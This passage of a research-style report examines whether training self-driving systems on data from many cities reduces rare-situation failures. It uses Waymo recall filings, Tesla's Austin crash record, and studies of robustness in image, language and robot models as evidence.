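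They also argue that varied training data reduces forgetting, and report that models trained on several sources kept more of their ability than models trained on the same amount of data from one source. Their comparison of two larger collections is less clear. A 3-billion-parameter model kept 64.3% of its ability when they retrained all parts of it on their 15 sources, while a published model with the same starting point kept 68.4% after training on 8 sources.

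The training method seems to matter more. Mao and colleagues froze the original network and added small modules that switch on in different kinds of scene. This raised retention to 79.0% with the 15 sources and 76.0% with the 8. The new model also scored higher than the original on traffic questions, 41.0 against 28.7, but it still detected fewer of the rare objects.

### The missing experiment on cities and rare events

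None of these studies both varies the number of cities in the training data and scores rare situations separately. That is the main experiment needed to test whether geographic diversity removes rare failures, and without it the evidence for premise 3 remains indirect.

Waymo could partly answer this with data it already has. Most segments in its rare-scene dataset come from three cities, which Xu and colleagues don't name, and several other cities appear only in the test set. Scoring planners separately on the three main cities and the test-only cities would show whether they handle rare scenes worse in cities missing from the training data. It wouldn't show whether training on 20 cities is better than training on three.

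In a full experiment, researchers would train the same planner on equal hours of driving from one, five and 25 cities. They would then test each version on two sets of scenes from unseen cities, one with local differences and one with events that are rare everywhere. A version trained on more cities might do better only because its data happened to include more of the rare events, so researchers would also need to count the examples of each event in the training data. Detecting a drop in failures from 20% to 15% would take about 900 scenes per version, or fewer if every version drove the same scenes and the analysis compared their results scene by scene. Existing closed-loop tests with 18 scenes are far too small to detect a drop of that size.

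If the version trained on 25 cities failed less often at events that are rare everywhere, even though its training data contained no more examples of them, that would be good evidence that variety itself helps. If it improved only on local differences, developers would do better to spend the same money searching their logs for rare events, or generating the ones they can't find.

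## What happened when robotaxis entered new cities

Robotaxi companies have been running a rough version of the missing experiment on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). If driving in more places prepares a system for rare situations, earlier kinds of failure should become less common as Waymo enters more cities. The comparison is only rough because Waymo also changed its software, its cars and the types of road it uses.

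### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. A year later, the company said their rate of serious crashes was 95% lower than that of human drivers. Rivers (2026) repeats this figure in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million of its driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human crash rates from police reports in the same areas. They excluded freeways and adjusted for injuries not reported to the police and for the busier streets where robotaxis tend to drive. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though the margin of error was wide because such crashes are rare.

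Accounting for three differences between robotaxis and human drivers could shrink this advantage considerably, but probably wouldn't reverse it. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo can also keep its cars off the road in bad weather, when many people still have to drive.

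Crash rates can't yet show whether individual new cities did worse than old ones. Suppose human drivers in a city have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles. An equally dangerous robotaxi fleet would have an 82% chance of driving its first million miles without one. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the fleet would need to drive 15 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. At 40,000 miles per car per year, 200 cars would take almost two years to drive that far. Ten new cities with fleets of that size would together cover the distance in about ten weeks, so Waymo could compare its newer cities as a group with its older ones much sooner.

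Hardly any of the failures that led to Waymo's recent recalls ended in a collision, so even a precise crash rate would miss most of them. A robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus or drive through roadworks without hitting anyone. The best sources on these failures are the reports Waymo files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A recall of this kind usually means a software update, so the cars can stay on the road.

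### Stopped school buses

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had its stop arm out and lights flashing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded similar violations. Waymo had opened to the public in both cities that year, so the violations looked like a problem with entering new cities.

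In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' failure to wait for stopped school buses to a software update. The cars had long had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that were stopping for a school bus as blocking it, so they drove on to clear the path. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

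The cars had therefore responded to the bus before they made the mistake. Rules on stopping for school buses vary by country, but Waymo had driven in American cities for years and says this behaviour appeared only with the August release. New cities may still have contributed if they had more school buses on the streets. Cameras on the buses in Austin would also have made violations there more likely to be detected.

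Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five violations after the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the fix.

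The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the new inquiry. If the fix had made no difference, about 80% of the incidents would have come in the later period, so a smaller majority could be consistent with substantial improvement.

However, Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which makes the fix look less effective. If the incidents also stopped then, they occurred within about 15 weeks of school, so the number per week can't have dropped by more than about 40% during that time. The drop per car could be somewhat larger, because the fleet was growing. NHTSA has not published the total, and its inquiry will cover both the fix and the causes of the later incidents.

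### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic signals across much of the city, and many Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars' inability to drive without working signals. According to Waymo, however, its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo said the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and the blackout produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

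Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes one minute. About 17 people can handle the requests if they are spread evenly. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. Remote help therefore requires far fewer staff when problems affect cars one at a time than when one event affects a whole city.

Citywide blackouts are rare everywhere, and San Francisco was one of the places Waymo knew best. Recordings from other cities might have made the cars hesitate less at dark traffic signals, but Waymo addressed the problem more directly by giving the cars information about regional power cuts.

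### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. According to Traffic Technology Today, another empty Waymo had ended up in high water on April 4 at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive in San Antonio.

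Floods fall between the two main categories, but San Antonio is prone to flooding and Waymo had only recently entered the city, so this is the strongest candidate in Waymo's record for a failure linked to a new place. It also suggests that geographic diversity can help in a way that has little to do with training, because Waymo found a weakness in San Antonio that could have affected its cars in any city with heavy rain.

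Waymo first responded to the April 20 incident by restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, rather than by training its cars to handle floods. It imposed the restrictions the same day, using weather controls and changes to its maps. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because the company had not yet supplied a permanent remedy.

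### Closed freeway lanes

Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. Waymo was long established in these markets, but its driverless cars had not carried the public on freeways before, and within six months they were driving into roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo or the state did next |
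|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, issued a recall and updated the software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars entered closed lanes eight times | Waymo released an update on November 6 |
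| November 9 | Three more cars entered lanes closed with cones | California banned Waymo from freeways, Waymo stopped using them nationwide and issued another recall |

The spring dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In it, Waymo says a car might enter the closed lane because it fails to recognise the construction zone or because it gives too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) recalled that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries in the 13 spring entries.

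The June remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when the software detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on June 25. By June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software, so the remedy was in place when cars entered closed lanes in October and November.

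The November 6 update did not end the problem either. Three days later, three more cars drove past the cones. In its federal filing, Waymo described the update as a way to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the November recall.

Press reports have given two different sizes for that recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions one report of 3,871 vehicles, but this is the figure for the June recall, given in both the June filing and NHTSA's (2026) letter acknowledging it. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driving on freeways without a driver. According to Rivers, each of the two November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems.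 This appears to be Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

### California's freeway ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". In one of the DMV's two recent examples, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass police on Highway 280 during a traffic break, when officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. Rivers reports that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

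The date of the Burlingame entries is uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts them on November 5, while the federal filing describes a group of three on November 9. If these were separate groups, the Burlingame cars are probably among the eight earlier entries and had not yet received the November 6 update. If they were the same group, they entered the closure after the update's release.

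Burlingame lies between San Francisco and Waymo's headquarters in Mountain View, in a region where the company has driven for many years, so unfamiliar territory probably doesn't explain the state's main complaint. Highway 101 has local features, but Waymo had ample opportunity to record them. Adding training data from Tokyo or Nashville seems an indirect way to prepare a car for roadworks half an hour from Waymo's offices.

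### A police officer hidden from view

The second November recall involved a police officer directing traffic, which is almost exactly the globally rare event this discussion uses as an example. A Waymo followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then blocked its view of the officer, and it had a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

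The car seems to have interpreted the officer's signal correctly at first. The difficult part was to retain the instruction while something, such as a passing lorry, hid the officer. This fits Koopman's argument about unusual combinations of familiar things. A training set might contain thousands of officers but very few who disappear from view halfway through a signal. Data from more cities would add a few more examples, but a developer could also create them by artificially hiding the officer for a few seconds in ordinary recordings.

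### Were the situations missing from the training data?

None of the filings describes what was in Waymo's training data, so they can't show whether failures come from situations missing from that data (premise 1). They do contain some evidence about whether the car had detected the hazard.

| Failure | Category | Had the car noticed the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Local difference, but common across the US | Yes, it had slowed or stopped |
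| Stopping at dark signals | Globally rare when it affects a whole city | Yes, it asked staff for confirmation |
| Driving into floodwater | Between the two categories | Yes, it slowed down |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | New type of road | In some cases it may not have |
| Passing a police traffic break | New type of road and an uncommon event | Unclear |
| Moving despite an officer's signal | Globally rare | Yes, before it lost sight of the officer |

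In most of these cases, the car detected something important and then made a poor decision, so a simple lack of examples is a less convincing explanation. With the school buses, one sensible aim, keeping out of the way, overrode another. Waymo describes some of the freeway entries similarly. Missing data could still have contributed, because a car may recognise water without having seen enough floods to know when to stop. But the known remedies mostly changed priorities, added information or kept the cars away, and none of the filings mentions data from more cities.

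Freeway closures also aren't very rare. Road crews close lanes somewhere in a large metropolitan area on most nights, and the signs and cones follow national standards. A system that repeatedly drives into closures struggles with a fairly common situation on a type of road it has only recently begun to use, and counting the cities where it operates would not reveal that.

### Counts without mileage

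The 13 spring entries happened within 38 days, and the 11 autumn entries within 40. These counts alone don't show whether the June remedy worked, because the rate per mile also depends on how far the cars drove on freeways in each period. If that distance doubled from spring to autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half. The spring count also begins and ends with an incident, which makes its rate look higher than it would over a longer period.

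For closed lanes, the number of closures the cars passed would be more useful than miles. If the fleet passed 1,000 closures a day in the autumn, eleven entries in 40 days would mean it failed at about one closure in 3,600, but if it passed only ten a day, it failed at one in 36. The first rate might compare well with that of human drivers, who also enter closed lanes, while the second would be alarming. Waymo could probably work out the true figure from its logs.

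The incidents also cluster. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and all seven of the May incidents happened on another. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake when they reach the same set of cones, so the 13 entries are closer to three independent failures, too few to estimate a trend. The clustering is also bad for the public, because a single fault can send many cars into one group of road workers in a night.

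City totals are also hard to compare. A city can have more incidents because it has more robotaxis, more school buses, more cameras or a more active regulator, even if the software performs no worse there. A fair comparison of old and new cities would require Waymo to publish how many times its cars encountered each hazard, along with how many times they failed.

### Tesla's record in Austin

Tesla's customers drive in far more places than Waymo's robotaxis do, so Tesla can draw on more varied data. If varied data were enough, Tesla should have been able to open a driverless service with little local preparation. Its robotaxi service launched in Austin in June 2025, in a limited area, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Tesla didn't begin to offer some rides without that employee until January 2026.

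By the middle of that month, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA. Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. These figures aren't comparable to Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes, because they include minor contact and crashes that other drivers caused.

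Several other differences make Tesla and Waymo hard to compare. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar. Tesla's employees may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused, which would make the software look safer than it is. Waymo's crash descriptions were public, but Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of the early crashes, so outsiders couldn't judge who was at fault in them.

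Tesla's crash count is therefore weak evidence for or against the value of geographic diversity. The need for an employee in the car is more informative, because it shows that after years of collecting data from a very large and widespread fleet, Tesla still did not trust its system to carry passengers without one in a limited part of one city. That counts against the view that varied data is sufficient, at least in the amounts Tesla had by 2025. It doesn't show that the data was useless, since nobody knows how the same system would have driven after training only on data from Austin.

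### Maps, remote staff and service limits

A robotaxi service can be safe even if its driving model has serious gaps, as long as the operator keeps the cars out of situations they can't handle. Waymo prepares for each new city with closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads, as Paoletto notes. It also maps the streets in advance. In California, it needs permission to expand its operating domain, the roads and conditions in which its cars may drive. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV approved one such expansion on November 21, 2025. In the letter, Waymo also asks the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

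A smooth launch with these safeguards does not demonstrate zero-shot transfer, because the car follows a prepared map, avoids flood-prone roads in heavy rain and gets human guidance at unusual junctions. Wayve's supervised drives involve less preparation for each city, but a person is ready to take over. In both cases, a good record reflects the whole operation and does not show how much varied training data contributed.

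Safeguards can also keep a failure out of incident counts before anyone has fixed it. Waymo's cars can't enter closed freeway lanes while they stay off freeways, and the flood restrictions should reduce flood incidents whether or not the software has improved. This is good for public safety, but someone who counted only incidents in early 2027 might conclude that the cars had learned to handle both hazards.

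Service limits slow learning because a fleet that avoids a hazard records few examples of it. This effect may be smaller in California than it first appears. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Testing with a person at the wheel requires a separate permit, so Waymo can apparently still send cars with safety drivers past the cones on Highway 101 and collect the examples it needs.

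## Evidence from image, language and robot models

Nobody has run the full experiment with cars on cities and rare events. Researchers working on images, text and household robots have run parts of it, often on a much larger scale, because they can train a model on deliberately narrow data and test it without endangering anyone.

### Effective robustness

A model that recognises more objects in ordinary photographs usually recognises more in unusual ones too. Higher accuracy on unusual photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model copes better with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects by defining *effective robustness*, the accuracy under a distribution shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. For a model *f*, it is

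$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the standard test, acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is a curve fitted to standard models.

Suppose standard models that score 80% on the ordinary test typically score 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. A model that scores 80% and 75% then has an effective robustness of +7 points, while one that scores 90% and 76% has −4. The second model is still the better choice for the shifted images because it gets more of them right. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out what makes models robust than for choosing between them.

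Taori and colleagues tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not help with natural shifts, such as a new test set collected in nearly the same way as the original. Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, but the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on that new test set shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

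When the team trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one image in 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. More data of the same kind therefore improved accuracy on ordinary and shifted images together, along the usual curve. Similarly, in NAVSIM, six times as much data from one city barely helped in other cities.

### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images from the web with their captions. It lost about 6 points on the new ImageNet test set, while most earlier models lost about 12. Because CLIP differed from those models in several ways, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of the smaller drop. The team recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained some models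 on the captions and others on ordinary labels. Captions added no robustness when the images were the same. The training method and the text prompts used at test time contributed little or nothing, and the earlier subsampling results had ruled out the size of the training set alone. The team concluded that the main cause was the greater variety of the training images.

The size of CLIP's advantage depends on how it is measured. Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned Flickr photographs in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). The Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ordinary test used Flickr images. A model tends to score lower on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data,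 which makes its score on shifted data look better than expected. When Shi and colleagues predicted accuracy on shifted data from both ordinary tests together, most of the apparent gains shrank. The transfer ratios for Boston and Singapore have a weakness similar to that of the single-test comparisons.

Varied training data could help by teaching a model something general, or simply by including images like those in the test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these explanations by removing drawings, paintings and similar images from a large web collection, then training CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images.

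| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs with 13 million drawings and paintings | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model lost more than half its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained none. The loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing drawings. Drawings are a local difference because they are common on the web but absent from a collection of photographs. The result supports premise 1 (that failures come from missing situations) and premise 2 (that more varied data supplies them).

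An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues overstate their case when they say that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of image. But some of that accuracy may come from images the filter failed to remove. The filter was about 98% precise, so perhaps a million images that were not clear photographs remained in the training set.

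A model trained on more photographs also needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Wayve's experience in the United States fits this pattern. Its model still needed local data, but broad earlier training helped it learn much more from a small amount.

### Rare concepts and the web's long tail

A tropical kingbird is a harder case than a drawing because pictures of it are uncommon in every large image collection. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training examples of a concept grew tenfold. If one tenfold increase raises accuracy by 10 points, raising it by 30 points takes a thousand times as many examples.

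The pattern held when the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared with purely synthetic data. But these comparisons are between different concepts, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for instance, looks much like other small snakes. So the finding doesn't establish exactly how much a model would improve with more pictures of wormsnakes.

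On a test of the 290 rarest concepts, models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models, so the gap between common and rare concepts need not be fixed.

The finding most relevant to driving is that the same concepts tended to be rare in all the datasets, even though their developers had collected and filtered them in very different ways. The correlations between the datasets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Adding another web dataset therefore brings more examples of rare concepts mainly because it brings more data, rather like adding another city in the hope of recording more police officers at red lights.

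In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 100 billion different image-text pairs and another on a random 10 billion of them, repeated ten times. Both used the same amount of compute. Given a photograph of a household item, the first model identified its region of origin 41.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the second. On the usual Western benchmarks, the tenfold increase in unique data made no significant difference.

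So average scores can also hide progress on the long tail. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would have concluded that the additional 90 billion examples did not help. The improvement was uneven, however. In the largest model tested, the error in guessing where a household item came from fell by 5.4 points, but the error in recognising the item fell by only 1.2.

Targeted changes to the data require far fewer resources. Wang and colleagues took seven uncommon languages that together made up 0.8% of the training data and raised each one's share to 1%. Results improved in those languages and worsened only slightly in common ones. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) likewise reports that a model recognized rare concepts better despite processing half as many training samples, because the method sampled those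 concepts more often. Performance on common concepts hardly changed. Both methods need at least some examples to repeat, so they are more like searching a fleet's logs for rare scenes than driving in new cities.

### Familiar things in new combinations

Koopman's example of a person holding a stop sign combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied this problem in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, using simple images such as coloured digits. They trained networks to identify two properties of each image, such as its digit and colour, using only some of the possible combinations.

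When each of three values of one property appeared with only one value of the other, accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60% to 80% with four times as many images. This result follows partly from the experiment's design. If every 3 in the training images is red, the images don't determine whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape, and adding another thousand red 3s doesn't change that. This is a simple case of causal confusion, and it shows why more varied images can help more than additional similar ones.

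Accuracy on new combinations reached 60% to 80% when training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations. When training covered more than three quarters, accuracy passed 90% on most of the datasets. A driving fleet can't collect data with that much coverage, because a thousand types of object in a thousand settings already make a million pairs, and real scenes combine more than two elements.

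Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value are enough for a network to generalise if it represents the two properties as separate parts that add up. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, have some of this structure but not enough to generalise reliably. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured the shortfall in CLIP with synthetic images of paired concepts. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the pairs least associated in its training captions than for the most associated pairs, and even common objects were harder to recognise in unusual pairings.

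### Rare facts in language models

Language models also do better on facts that appear more often in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, the team deleted them for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model on the remaining data. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion.

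Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more varied sources would help, because the same facts were rare in all five English text collections they examined (rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97). This matches the finding for images, but they inferred it from the counts and didn't train a model on a more varied mixture. Collections in other languages might contain facts that are rare in English, much as a new country contains traffic situations that are rare at home.

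Extending their trend, they also estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on rare questions. Newer models suggest that this estimate was far too high. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between facts a model has stored and facts it can produce when asked directly. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but had more trouble recalling them. Letting a model reason before answering helped it recall some of the facts it had missed.

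The rare facts came from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, and facts that appear in Wikipedia are not very obscure by the standards of the web. Model size still matters for more obscure facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes factual recall as depending on both model size and how frequent the topic is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses questions about obscure facts to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also finds that failures on uncommon knowledge have persisted while average performance has improved.

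The difference between storing and recalling a fact matters for premise 1 because a model can fail on something it has learned from its training data. Several of Waymo's failures look similar, since the cars had detected the hazard and then did the wrong thing.

Retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant text before it answers, avoids much of the difficulty with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave language models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search, accuracy improved most on rare facts. The search worked slightly less well for these facts, but the models no longer had to recall them from training.

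### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robots that handle objects are closer to cars, because they learn from demonstrations and act in the physical world. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the number of training environments, objects and demonstrations separately. Performance in new places roughly followed a power law in the number of environments and objects. Once each environment or object had enough demonstrations, adding more made almost no difference. The sidewalk robots showed much the same pattern outdoors.

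Four people needed only one afternoon to collect enough data for robots to perform two tasks in new environments and with new objects, succeeding about 90% of the time. But each model learned only one task, and a 90% success rate is much less adequate for a car than for a robot that can try again. A car that handled each junction correctly 90% of the time would get through 20 junctions without a mistake only 12% of the time.

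*π0.5* (2025) introduced a more general robot model, which the company Physical Intelligence built to carry out long household tasks. All its tests took place in environments that were not in the training data. Mock homes allowed repeatable comparisons, including how performance changes with the number of training environments, and three real homes provided a more realistic final test. Testing in new environments is stricter than testing on a random split of recordings, but three homes are far too few to draw any conclusions about rare household events. Even a perfect record in all three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in up to 63% of homes.

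In a later benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), π0.5's success rate fell from 93.3% under normal conditions to 73.8% when conditions shifted during a task. A competing model, FastWAM, did better under normal conditions, at 97.8%, but fell to 70.1%. The model with the better average performance therefore did worse under these shifts, contrary to premise 3, though only by a few points. One kind of shift in how the robot's actions were carried out reduced two other models' success rates to 0% and 5%. Models coped much better with changes in the wording of instructions.

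### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

These results support the claims, drawn from driving data, that new kinds of data usually help more than repeats and that average performance can change differently from performance on rare cases. Text also differs from driving in important ways, some of which make the long tail easier for a language model.

People write about unusual events because they are unusual. A driver who comes across a fallen power line may post about it, and the power company will have published advice. A fleet's cameras, by contrast, record events in proportion to how often they happen. Text therefore covers many situations that are nearly absent from driving logs. Its own long tail consists more of obscure facts than of dramatic events, so Kandpal's results give no reason to doubt that a language model has learned what a fallen power line is.

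A car whose model has learned about cables on the road from text still has to recognise one in its camera images, work out whether it can stop, and choose a path past it. Text contains little information about how a thin black cable looks on wet asphalt at night, or how hard to brake. Robots face the same difficulty, which may be why *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found that changes in language were easier to handle than changes in physical execution.

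A car can also look some things up. A map can show that a road floods, and Waymo now gives its cars information about regional power cuts. Retrieval works well for facts recorded in advance, such as a local ban on turning right on red, but less well for a hazard that appeared two minutes ago. The system must also identify what to look up, which it won't do if it detects nothing unusual in the scene.

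Driving also differs in how quickly a model must act and how much harm its mistakes can do. A person can reject a chatbot's wrong answer and ask again. A car at 65 mph travels 29 metres every second, and a collision can't be undone. Slowing down often gives the car more time, but it is less safe on a freeway, and a robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure will block the road, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

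### Problems that were not in the training data

Reasoning models have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and these proofs could not have been in their training data because nobody had found them yet. This result refutes the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that a model can only handle situations it has already seen. It also supports Kendall's hope that a model can learn something general and apply it to a new case.

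But mathematics is unusually favourable to this kind of success. A new proof may consist of familiar steps combined in a new way. The model can also make many attempts, and a computer can check a formal proof with complete reliability. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the 495 or so failures waste only computing time.

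A driving system can make several attempts before it acts, by proposing many paths and choosing the best, but it has nothing as reliable as a proof checker to judge them. A proof checker works as well on strange proofs as on ordinary ones. A network that scores paths has learned from driving data, so it may be wrong in the scenes where its scores matter most. If it fails to recognise a cable as dangerous, it may give its highest score to a path that crosses the cable, and proposing more paths would not help.

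So far, written reasoning has had little effect on how driving models perform in rare scenes. That could change as the models get faster and better at turning decisions into paths. Reasoning models may be useful sooner for offline work, where they can spend hours instead of a second searching logs for unusual scenes, designing simulated tests or looking for the common cause of several incidents. Any failures they find would still have to be fixed in the car.

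### Lessons for safety evaluation

Developers in any of these fields should keep whole kinds of data out of training, not just individual examples. Removing near-copies of test images would not have exposed CLIP's dependence on drawings, because millions of other drawings and paintings would have remained in the training data. For driving, this means holding out cities and types of event as well as streets. For a language model that answers medical questions, it could mean holding out a whole disease.

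They should also report results for important groups separately. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tests how well models that process images and text answer questions about everyday culture in different countries. On its questions with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95% for China and 67% for Algeria. If most users asked about China, an average weighted by use would be high despite the much lower score for Algeria.

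Testing on artificially altered data is a poor substitute for testing on naturally unusual data. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to added noise, blur and simulated weather had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on the new ImageNet test set, and that robustness to images deliberately altered to fool the model had a correlation of about zero. A planner that copes with artificial fog may still fail in a real storm. Simulated scenes remain useful for testing a known hazard, but developers need to check the results against real examples.

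The numbers from these studies don't transfer to self-driving cars. An exponent from sidewalk robots is of little use for estimating how many cities a car needs data from, and the number of documents a language model needs to learn a birthplace is even less useful. Counting websites or cities also doesn't measure coverage of rare events, because separate sources often have the same gaps.

Robotaxi failures are also weak evidence about chatbots, because a person usually decides what to do with a chatbot's answer. They are more relevant to AI agents that act on their own. An agent that can delete a database or send a payment gets only one attempt at some steps, even if it can think for an hour beforehand. Its developers can require a person to confirm those steps, but as with Waymo's remote staff during the blackout, that works only if enough people are available when many agents ask at once.
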